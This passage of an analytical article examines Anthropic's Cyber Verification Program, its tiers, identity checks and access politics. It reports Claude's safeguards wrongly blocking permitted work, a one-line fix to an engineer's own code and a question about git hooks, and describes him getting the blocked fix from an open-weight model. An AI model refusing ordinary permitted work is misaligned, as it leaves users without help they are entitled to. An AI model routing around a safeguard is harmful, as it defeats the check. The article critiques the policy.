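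The CVP also requires retention, on the Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. Organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos keep that exemption for internal use when they join. Under the earlier rules, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* told API customers with a no-retention agreement to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. This let them keep client documents out of the stored data, but helped little if the code they wanted to test was confidential.

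### A flaw found and a fix blocked

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), a senior product engineer recounts asking Claude Code in November 2026 whether his project had any easy security improvements. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix. He told it to go ahead, but Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work.

This looks like a false positive by Anthropic's own rules. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed finding vulnerabilities in your own source code and patching known issues among the things anyone could do. The description of the flaw was already in the conversation and may have made the repair look like preparation for an attack, but the engineer's account isn't detailed enough to tell. He also wanted to know whether published exploits would work against his service, and that kind of testing does fall under the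 program.

His options at that moment were roughly these:

| Option | Delay | What he must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Type the fix himself | Almost none | Nothing |
| Ask an older Claude model | Almost none | Nothing new, though it may also refuse |
| Join the Defense tier as an individual | About two days, if Anthropic meets its current target | Photo ID, perhaps a selfie, and his security work; retention applies |
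| Have his company join | About two days, plus any security changes | Company details and its security work; retention applies unless exempt |
| Join Daybreak Blue | No known target, plus time to get a security key | Proof of identity |
| Use an open-weight model, which anyone can download | Time to set it up | His code, to the hosting company, or to nobody if he runs it himself |

He chose the last. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union, confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the repair. Typing one line himself would have been quicker, but it wouldn't have shown that the flaw was gone. For someone who does this work every week, applying to the CVP in advance is probably worth the trouble, because two days is a long time to wait when you know about a flaw in a live product.

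### Passports, waiting and who gets left out

The engineer objected to handing over his passport and didn't trust Anthropic to keep it safe. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that a partner company, Persona, runs Anthropic's identity checks, and that Anthropic says it won't train models on identity data. Not training on the data doesn't address his concern about safekeeping, since a company can still leak a document it never trained on.

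He also complained of waiting several business days for an answer that might be no. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer within seven business days, and it has since cut the target for the Defense tier to two. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Even when approval is fast, customers have to fill out an application because of the classifier's mistakes. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, recalls asking Claude Code about new options for git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. He got a block and a link to the CVP application form. The link gave him a next step, but a better classifier would have made the application unnecessary.

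Small businesses have a stronger complaint about the Red Team tier. Individuals can't join it, however experienced they are. A one-person testing company can qualify if, for example, it was recently credited by name in the public catalogue of software flaws for discovering one. Without such proof, it needs at least two certified testers.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic can reject an organisation for reasons including the laws where it operates, the risk that someone could force it to share access, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. The US government takes part in the Specialized reviews, so a European grid operator's access depends partly on US officials.

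Anthropic has responded by offering some of the model's benefits without direct access to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source software and said that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches for a person to review. In October, Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans for open-source projects. These offerings help volunteer maintainers, who can get a scan without joining the CVP, but are less useful to independent testers hired to attack clients' systems.

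### Criminals with other models

The engineer's last objection is that criminals don't apply for anything, because they can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. Anthropic answers that its strongest models can give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work" to limit what attackers can do with those models.

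Each argument holds for a different kind of work. GLM 5.3 could test and repair the engineer's flaw, so blocking Claude from doing the same gave the public little protection. The case for strict checks is much better for exploits that only the strongest models can write. That case will weaken as open models improve, unless the strongest models stay as far ahead of them.

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) gives some evidence of what vetted defenders can do with such models. It reports that Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 have so far received a critical or high severity rating. The partner figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic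 thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The figures don't include a comparison with weaker models, so it's unclear how many of these findings depended on Mythos.

Neither company appears to have published how many people apply for verified access, how many it approves or how much less often it blocks the people it approves. Anthropic's 60% reduction in hacking interventions came from looser safeguards on Fable 5.1, not from verification.
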